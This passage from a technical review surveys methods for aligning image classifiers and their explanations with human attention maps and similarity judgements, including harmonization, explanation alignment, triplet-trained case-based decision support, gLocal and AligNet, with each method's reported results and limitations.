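*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) fine-tuned the attention weights of a ViT-B/16 on maps of where people's eyes rest in a picture, and compared the result with a shuffled control. Agreement with the eye-movement maps improved on five measures, and accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, corrupted and unusual photographs. The same procedure made a ResNet-50 both less accurate and less aligned. It is encouraging that the ViT lost no accuracy, but if a network's attention can change this much without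 affecting its accuracy, an attention map may reveal little about why the network gives its answers.

None of these experiments tested whether the new maps help anyone. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that attribution maps helped users spot biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. Fel considers two possible reasons. Networks may reason too differently from people, which harmonization is meant to address, or the maps may reveal too little, because they show which parts of an image affect a network's output but not which features it detects there. If the second reason is the main one, a harmonized map won't help much, since it may highlight the dog's face without showing whether the network responds to the eyes or the fur's texture.

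### Averaging agreement over many decisions

People usually inspect saliency maps one at a time, and can easily pick unrepresentative examples. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, propose averaging the agreement over a whole dataset and reporting the result alongside accuracy:

explanation alignment = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the agreement between the network and a human-defined region on image i. Bang and colleagues measure it in two ways. The first is the overlap measure from the X-ray experiments. The second, the Pointing Game, is 1 if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region and 0 otherwise. The region can come from existing annotations, such as ImageNet's object boxes, so computing Aᵢ requires no new clicks.

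They tested it on handwritten digits with a coloured square in the top-left corner. One network trained on images where the colour indicated the digit, and another on images with random colours. Both scored at least 98% on test images where the colour indicated the digit, but the highest-scoring pixel lay on the digit in 69.9% of the images for the second network and only 4.8% for the first. On test images with random colours, the first network's accuracy fell to 46%. The average showed that the first network was using a shortcut, even if nobody had suspected the square beforehand.

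Even the sound network's top pixel fell outside the digit in 30% of the images. It almost never fell on the square, so in those cases it must have been on the black background. That isn't necessarily a fault, because an empty space where an 8 would have a stroke is good evidence for a 3.

Bang and colleagues found a similar result with faces. They trained a network to detect smiles using photographs in which most black-haired people were smiling and most blond people weren't. The network scored 93.6% on similar photographs, but the highest-scoring pixel in its map was never on the mouth. For a network trained on balanced photographs, that pixel was on the mouth 26.3% of the time. They then trained three networks on balanced photographs and compared the networks' maps with several regions of the face.

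| Network | Accuracy (%) | Top pixel on mouth (%) | Top pixel on nose (%) | Top pixel on eyes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 93 | 84.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 92 | 0.2 | 54.3 | 2.4 |
| C | 93 | 39.0 | 29.8 | 1.3 |

Network B looks as suspicious as the network that had learned hair colour if the mouth is the only region that counts. But its top pixel was nearly always on the face, and a smile changes other parts of the face as well as the mouth. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate a network, but it doesn't prove that the network is wrong. The score also depends on what the annotator thought to include in the region.

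Bang and colleagues also scored 195 ImageNet networks. Some were accurate but had low explanation alignment, and others were the reverse. A network can base its answer only on the apple in an image and still be wrong, for example because it recognises only red apples. Explanation alignment also didn't predict how well a network could learn the classes of CIFAR-100, another image dataset, from one example of each. This fits the X-ray experiments, where better maps didn't reliably lead to better generalisation.

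The choice of explainer had a large effect on the overlap score, which ranged from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. With input gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because a transformer processes an image in patches and its gradient maps often consist of rectangular blocks. The same problem casts some doubt on the trade-off Fel and colleagues found, since they also used input gradients for every type of network. But it can't explain all of the trade-off, because only about ten of their 84 networks were transformers, and ConvNext, the most accurate, is convolutional.

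### Newer and larger models

The trade-off persisted in 2025. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of networks with the ClickMe maps, including some that classify ImageNet photographs at least as well as people. Alignment peaked at an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. It dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which increasingly relied on cues such as background textures. Adversarial training also makes attributions more stable, so this result suggests that resistance to small changes and agreement with people go together to some extent. The researchers smoothed the gradients, so their figures aren't comparable with the 38% for DenseNet121.

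They found a similar reversal in how well networks predict monkey neurons, which on one benchmark began at an ImageNet accuracy of about 70%. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) instead found that its networks, averaged over eight benchmarks, matched brain activity better as they became more accurate, though the gains were smaller at the top. The results may differ partly because of the range of accuracies compared, since the 2026 analysis counts any network above 40% as highly accurate. Its results concern brain activity, so they don't contradict the finding about importance maps.

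Models can also be compared with people by their mistakes, which requires neither maps nor brain recordings. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) distorted images in several ways and found that people's errors resembled other people's errors more than they resembled almost any model's. Networks evidently still rely on partly different features from those people use.

In *Capability != Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that people understood the features inside large general-purpose image models, such as CLIP and DINOv3, less well than those inside networks trained on labelled images. But a model's performance on tasks didn't predict how well people understood its features. High accuracy may therefore conflict with human-like explanations only under current methods of achieving it.

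ClickMe remains in use as a benchmark. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), for example, applies it to models that learn both to generate and to classify images. Training on the maps has spread to more model designs, but apparently not to much larger models. Fel and colleagues did not harmonize CLIP because training it takes a massive investment, and they thought it might need more maps. Linsley and colleagues left out all networks trained on data beyond ImageNet, since ClickMe covers only part of ImageNet. By 2025 they no longer saw collecting more clicks as the main way forward, and proposed training networks on something closer to the moving, changing scenes that animals learn from.

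The most accurate harmonized network in the table scores 78.6%, while the ordinary networks with the worst alignment tend to score well above 80%. The claim that harmonization does not reduce accuracy is therefore based on networks that were not especially accurate to begin with.

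## Training on judgements of which examples look alike

The importance maps used in harmonization record which parts of an image matter to people. People can also judge which whole images look alike. These judgements are relevant to example-based explanations, which support a prediction by showing past cases. The example shown is usually the nearest neighbour, the training image whose representation is closest to the new image's, but people may not find the two images similar.

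Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained networks on triplet judgements so that examples close together in the network's representation would also look similar to people. They consider two uses. To justify a prediction, the system shows the nearest neighbour with the predicted label. In neutral decision support, it hides the prediction, shows the nearest neighbour from each class and leaves the decision to the person.

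### Why one representation has to do both jobs

A separate network trained only on human similarity would probably find better lookalikes. But suppose the classifier called an image a butterfly because of the leaf behind it. The second network would still find a butterfly with the same wing pattern, and the viewer would conclude that the wings had decided the matter. Liu and colleagues call this persuasion rather than justification. They therefore search for neighbours in the classifier's own last layer before the output, and train that layer on both labels and triplets:

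L = (1 − λ) × Σ −log p(y | x) + λ × Σ max(0, d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1)

The first sum is the task loss over labelled images. The second is the triplet-margin loss, where r is a reference image, a is the image a person judged more similar to r, b is the other image, and d is the Euclidean distance between representations. The paper multiplies the task loss by λ instead, which makes no difference when λ is 0.5, its usual value.

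Suppose a person says that a looks more like r than b does, but the network places a at a distance of 5 from r and b at 4.5. The triplet loss is 5 − 4.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the network gives r's correct class a probability of 0.9, the task loss is 0.105, and the total is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.80. Training moves a closer to r and b farther away. At distances of 4.4 and 5.1, the triplet loss is 0.3, and it reaches zero once a is closer to r than b is by at least 1. The network can't bring the triplet loss to zero by giving every image the same representation, because the loss for each triplet would then be 1.

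But sharing a representation doesn't guarantee an honest justification. Suppose each representation is a pair of numbers (c, s) and the classifier's output depends only on c. The loss allows training to satisfy the labels through c and the triplets through s, and it allows s to vary much more than c within a class. In that case, s determines which neighbour is nearest, and the example reveals as little about the prediction as one from a separate network.

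A fixed distance may also be the wrong model of how people judge similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that Tversky rejected distance-based theories in 1977 because people's judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. A Euclidean distance is the same in both directions and in every context. Nosofsky later showed that distances can fit people's judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context, but the triplet loss here learns a single set of distances.

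### A test with simulated people

Liu and colleagues first used 2,000 drawings of two fictional insects. Head and body size determined the species, while tail length and texture were irrelevant. A simulated person judged similarity by a weighted distance over these four features and provided 40,000 triplets. In the decision task, the simulated person saw the nearest neighbour from each species and chose the label of the one that looked closer.

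The researchers changed the weights to control how well the simulated person's sense of similarity suited the task. The first column of the table measures this as the person's accuracy if they copied the label of the drawing they found most similar. The other columns give the percentage of correct decisions with examples from different networks. "Filtered" means the researchers removed triplets in which the person had preferred an image of the wrong species to one of the right species.

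| Person's own similarity | Labels only | Triplets only | Both, all triplets | Both, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 75.9 |
| 80 | 89.9 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 90.1 |
| 92 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 94.9 |
| 100 | 92.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With all the triplets, the combined training was worse than training on labels alone, except when the person's sense of similarity suited the task perfectly. The reason is that a network that reproduced this sense of similarity exactly would show the person the most similar drawing from each species. By choosing the closer one, the person would in effect copy the label of the most similar drawing in the whole training set, so their accuracy would equal the accuracy in the first column. The results with all triplets roughly follow that column. To help more, a network has to depart from the person's judgement where that judgement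 is misleading, and filtering pushes it to do so.

Because filtering uses the labels, the triplets might help only by supplying label information a second time. Two controls tested this with the simulated person at 92%. The first replaced the person's judgements with triplets derived from the labels, in which a always had the same label as r and b had the other label. The second used only the person's judgements between two candidates of the same species, which contain no information about labels.

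| Training | Preferred, same species (%) | Preferred, other species (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | n/a | n/a | 89.7 |
| Label-derived triplets | 50.9 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Same-species triplets | 89.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| Filtered triplets | 88.9 | 95.8 | 94.9 |

The middle columns show how often the simulated person found a network's example more similar to the test image than the example from the labels-only network. Label-derived triplets had almost no effect on the examples of the right species and made decisions much worse, possibly because the network overfitted. Same-species triplets worked as well as filtered ones. They can't contradict the labels, since both candidates share a label. These results are strong evidence that the judgements themselves caused the gain, at least for a simulated person who is perfectly consistent and notices only four features.

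### Decisions by real people

For the first human study, Liu and colleagues used 200 ImageNet photographs of two kinds of butterfly and two kinds of moth. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and each person judged 50 triplets, for a total of 4,000. The second study used 3,166 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia. Because X-rays are harder to compare, 100 people judged only 20 triplets each, for a total of 2,000.

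Other participants then classified test images. Beside each image, they saw one labelled example from each class, but not the network's prediction. The table gives the percentage they got right. In the "persuasive" rows, participants saw the nearest example of the predicted class and the farthest example of the other class.

| Examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 77.5 | 65.9 |
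| Nearest of each class, ordinary network | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Nearest of each class, human-compatible network | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| Persuasive, ordinary network | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Persuasive, human-compatible network | 97.8 | 90.0 |

The human-compatible network, trained on both labels and triplets, helped people far more than the ordinary one. On the insects, the ordinary network's neighbours were significantly worse than random examples, and on the X-rays they were no better. Random examples are a valuable control because people can improve with explanations that contain no information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Seeing the two nearest neighbours improved their decisions, but so did seeing heat maps that highlighted random words.

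Triplet training reduced the networks' own accuracy only slightly or not at all. On the insects, the ordinary network scored 97.5% and the triplet-trained versions scored between 97.5% and 100%. The test set had 40 photographs, so the largest difference was one photograph. On the X-rays, the ordinary network scored 97.3% and the triplet-trained versions scored between 95.4% and 97.1%. With about 633 test images, the worst version made about 12 more errors than the ordinary network.

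Even with the best neutral examples, people were less accurate than the networks, slightly on the insects and by at least 16 points on the X-rays. Anyone who wanted only the right answer would do better to accept the network's prediction. The reason to show examples is that people might catch the network's mistakes, but the participants never saw its predictions, and on the insects it made at most one mistake.

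### Why decisions improved when the examples barely looked better

Liu and colleagues found little difference in how similar the new and old examples looked to the test images, though such a difference could explain these gains. They showed 30 people each test insect with two examples of its own class, one from each network. People chose the human-compatible network's example 53.2% of the time (p = 0.04), against 50% by chance. On X-rays, 50 people chose it 51.6% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.38). Yet correct decisions rose by 35 points on the insects and 15 on the X-rays.

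The wording of the decision task helps explain this. Screenshots in the first author's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024), show that participants answered the question "Which reference image looks more similar to the test image?" The two reference images were labelled "Butterfly" and "Moth". The supposed classification task was therefore another triplet judgement, this time with reference images from different classes. A participant who knew nothing about moths could get every answer right as long as the reference image from the correct class looked more similar to the test image.

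The result thus depends on both examples, but the direct comparison covered only the one from the correct class. If the correct-class examples looked about equally similar for both networks, most of the improvement probably came from the one from the wrong class. The ordinary network may have shown moths that looked too much like the butterfly. This would also explain how its neighbours could be worse than random ones, because a random moth seldom resembles a particular butterfly.

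Before the human study, however, the researchers ran the same comparison with a network trained only on triplets in place of a person. By this stand-in's measure, the human-compatible network's wrong-class examples were more similar to the test image than the other network's 97.5% of the time, which should make decisions harder. But the stand-in also predicted 87.5% correct decisions with either network, whereas people scored 95.3% with one and 60.5% with the other, so it is a poor guide to what people saw. Asking people to compare the wrong-class examples would settle whether they see the same difference.

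The comparison counts how often people preferred an example, not by how much, so the new correct-class examples could also have been much better for a minority of images and slightly worse for the rest. This would take an odd coincidence, because if the new example always won on 35% of the images, it would have to lose 72% of the comparisons on the others for its overall win rate to be 53.2%.

The evidence for a better match with human similarity judgements is weakest on X-rays, where the ordinary network agreed with people on 57% to 59% of unseen triplets and the versions trained with triplets agreed on 56% to 60%. The appendix's text gives a best figure of 72.2%, which contradicts its table. On the insects, agreement rose from 61–63% to 71–76%. LPIPS, a ready-made measure of how similar two images look, agreed with people on only 55% of the insect triplets, so a stand-in for human judgement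 can be a poor one.

The size of the gain on insects is uncertain too. The 35-point gain corresponds to about 14 of the 40 test photographs, and everyone in a given condition judged the same images with examples from the same network. The tiny p-values mean that other people would probably respond to these examples in the same way, but they don't show that retraining the networks would produce an equally large gap. Besides the triplets, the two networks differed in the size of their representations, which was 50 numbers for the human-compatible network and 512 for the ordinary one. The researchers chose the better size for each kind of training, based partly on results on the test images. They didn't repeat the label-derived or same-class controls with real people.

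### Judgements that contradict the labels

The insect network in the human study used filtered triplets. Filtering removed 15.75% of the insect judgements and 20.69% of the X-ray judgements. These shares understate how often appearance misled people, because a judgement can contradict the labels only in a mixed triplet, which has one candidate from each class. Random sampling from balanced classes would make about half of the triplets mixed. If that was the proportion here, people preferred the wrong class in roughly a third of the mixed insect triplets and two-fifths of the mixed X-ray triplets.

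Leaving these judgements out makes the network a worse model of how people judge similarity. For the smaller insect network, agreement with people fell from 76.2% to 70.7%. In the simulated comparison, filtering also made the wrong-class examples look less similar to the test image and the correct-class examples slightly more similar. Both changes make the right answer easier to see, but they also make the evidence somewhat less neutral, because the removed cases are the ones where a person would have mistaken a moth for a butterfly.

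The persuasive way of choosing examples goes much further in this direction. With the combined training, it led the simulated person to make 100% correct decisions, even when the person's own sense of similarity was no better than chance. The network's predictions were always right in that test, so the person was just following them. When a prediction is wrong, the same method shows the closest example of the wrong class and the least similar example of the right one. Liu and colleagues used the method only to evaluate representations and advise against using it in practice, since it probably leads people to rely too much on the model.

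For the same reason, they reject human accuracy as the sole goal. A system could raise accuracy by manipulating people with misleading examples. That concern also applies to the framework in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, which does not use similarity judgements and instead directly optimises what people see to improve their decisions.

### Whose judgements to use

Triplets from the public are cheap to collect. The insect judgements cost $76 and the X-ray judgements $80, and the typical participant finished in under three and a half minutes. But that is only about ten seconds per pair of X-rays, and participants had no medical training beyond a short introduction to where the lungs and heart are. They may have judged by the most conspicuous features, such as the picture's brightness or the patient's build, and missed the signs of disease.

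In this study, laypeople both judged which examples looked alike and made the decisions. Liu and colleagues expect the method to work with experts too but haven't tested this. A radiologist might see nothing medically important in common between two X-rays that look alike to a layperson.

Later work on medical images uses text that doctors have already written. *RadIR* (2025) ranks X-rays and scans by how similar their radiology reports are, and trains a search system on these rankings. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) pairs images from published case reports that cite each other, matching them by type of abnormality. It notes that two chest scans with the same label, such as "mass/lesion", can show unrelated abnormalities, so labels are too coarse here as well. Both approaches capture clinical similarity, but two cases with similar reports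 may still look different, even to a doctor.

### Earlier work on skin lesions

Five years before the insect study, Codella, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)*, combined labels with human similarity judgements to find neighbours for photographs of skin lesions. They had a non-expert group photographs that looked alike, then generated triplets from the groups instead of collecting them directly. They diagnosed melanoma by a vote among the nearest neighbours. The table shows the AUC for ten neighbours and how many of the ten came from the same human-made group as the test image.

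| Training | AUC | Neighbours from the same group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces only, no lesions | 0.681 | 2.9 |
| Diagnoses, ordinary task loss | 0.709 | 3.0 |
| Diagnoses, triplets | 0.757 | 2.6 |
| Diagnoses, plus groups made without knowing them | 0.754 | 3.1 |
| Groups within each diagnosis, all others dissimilar | 0.749 | 3.8 |
| Groups within each diagnosis, only other diagnoses dissimilar | 0.774 | 3.7 |

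Triplets derived from diagnoses improved the predictions but gave neighbours that looked less alike than those from a face-recognition network not trained on lesions. Label-derived triplets also didn't produce more similar examples in the control on fictional insects. The method in the last row did well on both measures. It never pushed apart two lesions with the same diagnosis merely because they belonged to different groups.

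As with filtering, the gain in accuracy came when the human judgements couldn't contradict the labels. Groups made without knowing the diagnoses increased the number of similar neighbours, but accuracy was slightly lower than with triplets based on diagnoses alone. Even with the best method, fewer than four in ten neighbours came from the right group, and its accuracy was well below the 0.874 that the best system in a public competition had reached on these images. A single person made the groups, and Codella and colleagues didn't test whether the neighbours helped anyone make a diagnosis.

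Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, extended the idea to any kind of explanation that people can supply with the training data. For each pair of examples with representations f₁ and f₂, the loss is 1 − cos(f₁, f₂) if their labels are similar and max(0, cos(f₁, f₂) − m) if their labels are different, where m is a margin. A second term, with its own weight, has the same form but compares the examples' explanations instead of their labels. To explain a new case, the system averages the explanations of its nearest neighbours.

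The explanations for 10,000 photographs were ratings of 11 attributes related to their appeal. Adding these ratings to the loss raised the accuracy of predicted appeal only from 51.1% to 52.6% and barely changed the error in the predicted attributes. Accuracy in predicting how pleasant molecules smell rose from 60.9% to 65.2%, or three more correct answers out of 69.

The effect on explanations was larger for skin lesions, where each image's explanation was its human-made group. According to *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019), a later version of the work, neighbours from an ordinary classifier identified the right group for 26% of the images. Training the distances on diagnoses reduced this to 16%, while training them on the groups raised it to 34%. A classifier trained to name the group directly did better than all of these, at 41%.

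These explanations are plausible by design because they come from people, but they aren't necessarily faithful to the model's reasoning. Codella and colleagues say they aim to replicate a person's reasoning, not to probe the model's.

### Whether the most similar example is the best one

Recent experiments on teaching support the idea that examples work better when the person and the machine agree about similarity. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 480 people saw a grid of items and labelled them after a machine teacher revealed one labelled example per class. The teacher chose its examples using a copy of the grid with some items swapped, so the researchers could control exactly how much its view of similarity differed from the participants' view.

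People generally learned more from teachers whose grid resembled their own. A teacher that mislabelled 40% of the items but had a similar grid was about as helpful as one that made no errors but had a very different grid. The pattern was less clear when the classes formed columns, which people apparently didn't expect. The researchers added the teachers' errors afterwards, in the analysis, and the task is much simpler than reading an X-ray. But the experiment isolates the effect of shared similarity better than the studies with trained networks, in which other things also changed.

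Showing people a similar example can mislead them when the model is wrong. Suppose a network misreads a badly written 4 as a 6. The nearest 6 in the training data may be an odd one that looks like a 4, which makes the mistake seem reasonable, whereas a typical 6 would reveal it. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this idea on 98 English speakers who couldn't read the digits of Kannada, an Indian script. One group saw the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class, and the other saw three examples close to that class's median image, which were on average farther from the digit being classified.

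People shown typical examples rated wrong predictions at 2.49 on a five-point scale of how correct they seemed, while people shown nearest neighbours rated them at 2.83. Both groups rated correct predictions at about 4.3. Typical examples therefore made errors easier to notice without making people doubt correct answers. However, the formula that ranks the examples doesn't include the digit being classified. If it ranks the whole class, every digit with the same predicted label gets the same three examples, which illustrate the class but don't explain the particular prediction.

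This is a problem for justification by similar examples, because training on human similarity could make a wrong prediction look more convincing. There is some evidence that examples carry this risk. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people tended to follow confident but wrong advice more often when it came with examples than when it came with important features or rules. Neutral decision support partly avoids the problem by showing an example from every class. But Liu and colleagues note that when an image lies close to the boundary between classes, both examples may look so much like it that people can't tell which is closer.

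## Reshaping general-purpose image models with similarity judgements

Liu and colleagues collected new judgements for each task, but models that people adapt to many tasks need judgements about all sorts of objects. A dataset called THINGS provides these. In each trial, a person saw three photographs and picked the odd one out, which marked the other two as the most similar pair. The dataset contains 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, with one photograph per object.

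The three photographs were drawn at random, so a trial might show a hammer, a goat and a sofa. The answers therefore mostly reflect broad categories such as animals, food and tools. They are also noisy. In a separate test, 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, and a person's answer matched the majority of the others only 67.8% of the time (Avitan and Golan, 2025, *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*). A model that predicts single answers can't be expected to do much better than that. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

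### Rearranging categories without moving neighbours

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, left the network itself unchanged and fitted a linear map to its output. The map turns each representation x into Wx + b. If S(a, b) is the dot product of the mapped representations of images a and b, the model's probability that a and b are the most similar pair in a triplet is

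p(a, b) = e^S(a, b) / (e^S(a, b) + e^S(a, c) + e^S(b, c))

The alignment loss is the average of −log p over the pairs that people chose. If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to a chair, then p for the dog and the cat is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be 1.10.

Their first version, the "naive" transform, minimised this loss plus λ‖W‖², a standard penalty on large weights. It matched human similarity judgements well but lost fine detail. Suppose one number in the representation separates animals from furniture and another separates breeds of dog. Hardly any THINGS triplet depends on the second number, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero, and the breeds end up with nearly the same representation. In CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, only 12.2% of ImageNet photographs kept the same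 nearest neighbour after the naive transform.

The "gLocal" transform, short for global-local, adds protection for the neighbours:

(1 − α) × alignment loss + α × local loss + λ‖W − cI‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and c is the average of W's diagonal entries. The last term pulls W towards a rescaling, so directions that the judgements don't need stay as they were. The local loss turns each ImageNet photograph's similarities to all the others into probabilities, before and after the mapping, and grows when the two sets differ. With this transform, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. A version without the local loss kept 73.7%, so the last term accounts for most of the preserved neighbours.

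The table shows results for two CLIP models. "Five examples" is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on five labelled images per class. "Anomalies" is the AUC for spotting images that don't belong to a class, based on their distance to the nearest images in that class. Both are averages over several datasets.

| Model | Transform | Odd one out (%) | Five examples (%) | Anomalies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
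| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 52.8 | 53.1 | 89.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Naive | 59.9 | 41.2 | 90.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | gLocal | 59.9 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L | None | 46.7 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Naive | 60.1 | 47.6 | 92.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L | gLocal | 60.1 | 69.9 | 95.2 |

With five examples, the naive transform lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points, while gLocal raised it by about two points and matched human similarity judgements equally well. The gains were largest when the classes were broad and the test images showed kinds of object missing from the training images. On one such dataset, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On finer distinctions, such as types of texture, accuracy fell slightly for two of the four CLIP models.

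As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the transform to triplets in which the odd one out was always an object that people had not chosen. Accuracy either stayed the same or fell sharply, so the gains depend on the content of the judgements. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels did not improve consistently. The researchers suspect that a linear map can only bring out concepts that a network already has.

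### Passing the judgements on to other networks

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used the judgements to retrain whole networks with a method called AligNet. Because 1,854 photographs are too few for that, they first fitted a linear map to a strong teacher network, SigLIP, which is a relative of CLIP. The map raised SigLIP's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%. They then used the adjusted teacher to label triplets of ImageNet photographs.

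They fitted the teacher to people's uncertainty as well as their choices. Most triplets have an answer from only one person, so they used a separate statistical model to estimate how people would divide over each triplet. If that model estimates a split of 50%, 30% and 20%, the teacher's loss is lowest when it assigns the same probabilities. The earlier loss would have rewarded the teacher for being certain of the one person's answer.

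Next, the researchers sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters and drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. They trained the other networks, the students, to minimise

KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities) + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, θ stands for the student's weights and θ* for their values before this training.

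To test the students at several levels, they collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. Some triplets mixed broad categories, some showed three images from one category, and some had two images from one category and one from another. The table gives the share of triplets on which a network's choice matched the majority's. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and the ViT-B learned from ImageNet's labels. In the "plain teacher" rows, the teacher had not been fitted to human judgements.

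| Network | Training | Broad categories (%) | Within a category (%) | Category boundary (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | Original | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT-B | Plain teacher | 56.2 | 57.0 | 91.7 |
| ViT-B | Human-fitted teacher | 67.7 | 60.0 | 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | Original | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| DINOv2 | Plain teacher | 49.4 | 55.3 | 88.5 |
| DINOv2 | Human-fitted teacher | 68.6 | 62.2 | 93.5 |
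| One person | n/a | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The plain teacher is a control for the effect of copying a stronger network. Copying accounts for about 20 of the ViT-B's 32-point gain on broad categories, and human judgements account for the other 12 or so. Copying alone made DINOv2 worse, so its whole gain came from the judgements. The retrained networks can beat "one person" because that row compares an individual with the majority of the others, and individual quirks cause some disagreement with the majority.

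After training, the students' uncertainty was also more like people's. On broad categories, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from below 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

Accuracy mostly rose too. With one labelled image per class, it improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks often misclassify, every network improved, by up to 9.5 points. Some of the gain may again come from copying a strong teacher model.

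### What the new arrangement does for explanations

Both methods most directly affect explanations by example, which depend on distances between representations, and leave the computation of attributions unchanged. gLocal's main strength, preserving most nearest neighbours, limits its use for explanations by example. The nearest neighbour stays the same for about three-quarters of photographs, so a system that shows it would usually show the same picture as before. That figure comes from a pool of 50,000 photographs, where nearly every image has a close match. The global arrangement matters more in a small collection, or when the system must show an example from another class, because the nearest available image may be far away.

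AligNet probably changes more of the examples. In the original ViT-B, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and after retraining they lay close to other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues asked people to judge cases where the retrained network and a version trained without human judgements gave different answers. Every participant chose the retrained network's answer more often. So people would probably find its examples more similar, though this doesn't show whether the examples would help anyone judge a prediction.

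The examples would be faithful only if the classifier itself uses the new representation. If the map is used only to find convincing pictures, the result is the kind of persuasion that Liu and colleagues rejected. AligNet makes this mistake less likely because it changes the network's own weights.

### Predicting what people learn from examples

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks' representations predict how people work out what a few examples have in common and apply it to new cases. In one task, 91 people delivered 120 pictured gifts, each to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes, and learned after each delivery whether it was right. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the other task, 82 people chose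 between pairs of pictures to collect points under a similar rule. No picture appeared twice, so participants had to generalise.

The researchers tested 86 networks. For each one, they trained a linear model on the network's representations of the pictures a participant had seen so far, then measured how well the linear model's estimates for the next picture predicted the participant's choice. CLIP models did best on both tasks.

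The 86 networks included three human-aligned kinds: gLocal models, networks harmonized with human importance maps, and DreamSim, which learned from people's similarity judgements of synthetic images. None of the three methods consistently improved predictions of people's choices. Some gLocal and harmonized models did better than the same networks without the alignment method, but DreamSim did worse. The result is particularly disappointing for gLocal because the tasks' hidden rules came from a model of the same THINGS judgements that gLocal trains on. The harmonized and gLocal models did get better at the tasks themselves on average, so they gained more in accuracy than in resemblance to people.

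Different measures of human likeness can conflict. Across the networks, success at predicting choices correlated at 0.54 with odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS but at −0.48 with agreement with the ClickMe maps. Demircan and colleagues suggest that using the same pixels as people may conflict with arranging whole images as people do. Network size could also explain the result, since larger networks predicted choices better, and Fel and colleagues had found that more accurate networks, which are often larger, agree less with ClickMe.

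### Explaining why two images look alike

A distance between two images doesn't show which features make them similar. *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (Truong, Pesenti and Hasson, 2024) describes a method that looks for those features without retraining the network. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces 512 feature maps, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. For a single picture, the method removes one map at a time and measures how well the network's distances from that picture to 119 others still correlate with people's similarity ratings. The more the correlation falls, the more weight the removed feature map gets in the final heat map. For a truck with a colourful banner, the heat map highlighted the area around the wheels, which is plausible because wheels help to tell trucks from trains and motorcycles.

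These heat maps depend on the network as well as on the human ratings. Truong and colleagues compared two copies of VGG-16 trained on different image collections, using the same human ratings for both. The median correlation between the two copies' heat maps was 0.80 for animals but only 0.56 for vegetables.

Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *AlignFace*, instead build the explanation into the model. AlignFace estimates how much two faces differ in each of 20 named attributes, such as eye colour, jaw width and forehead height, and combines the estimates into an overall distance:

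d = σ(β + Σ fᵢ(Δcᵢ))

Here Δcᵢ is the estimated difference in attribute i, β is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Each fᵢ is a learned curve that can bend but never decreases, so a larger difference in any attribute can't make the faces count as more alike. A user can read each attribute's contribution directly from its curve.

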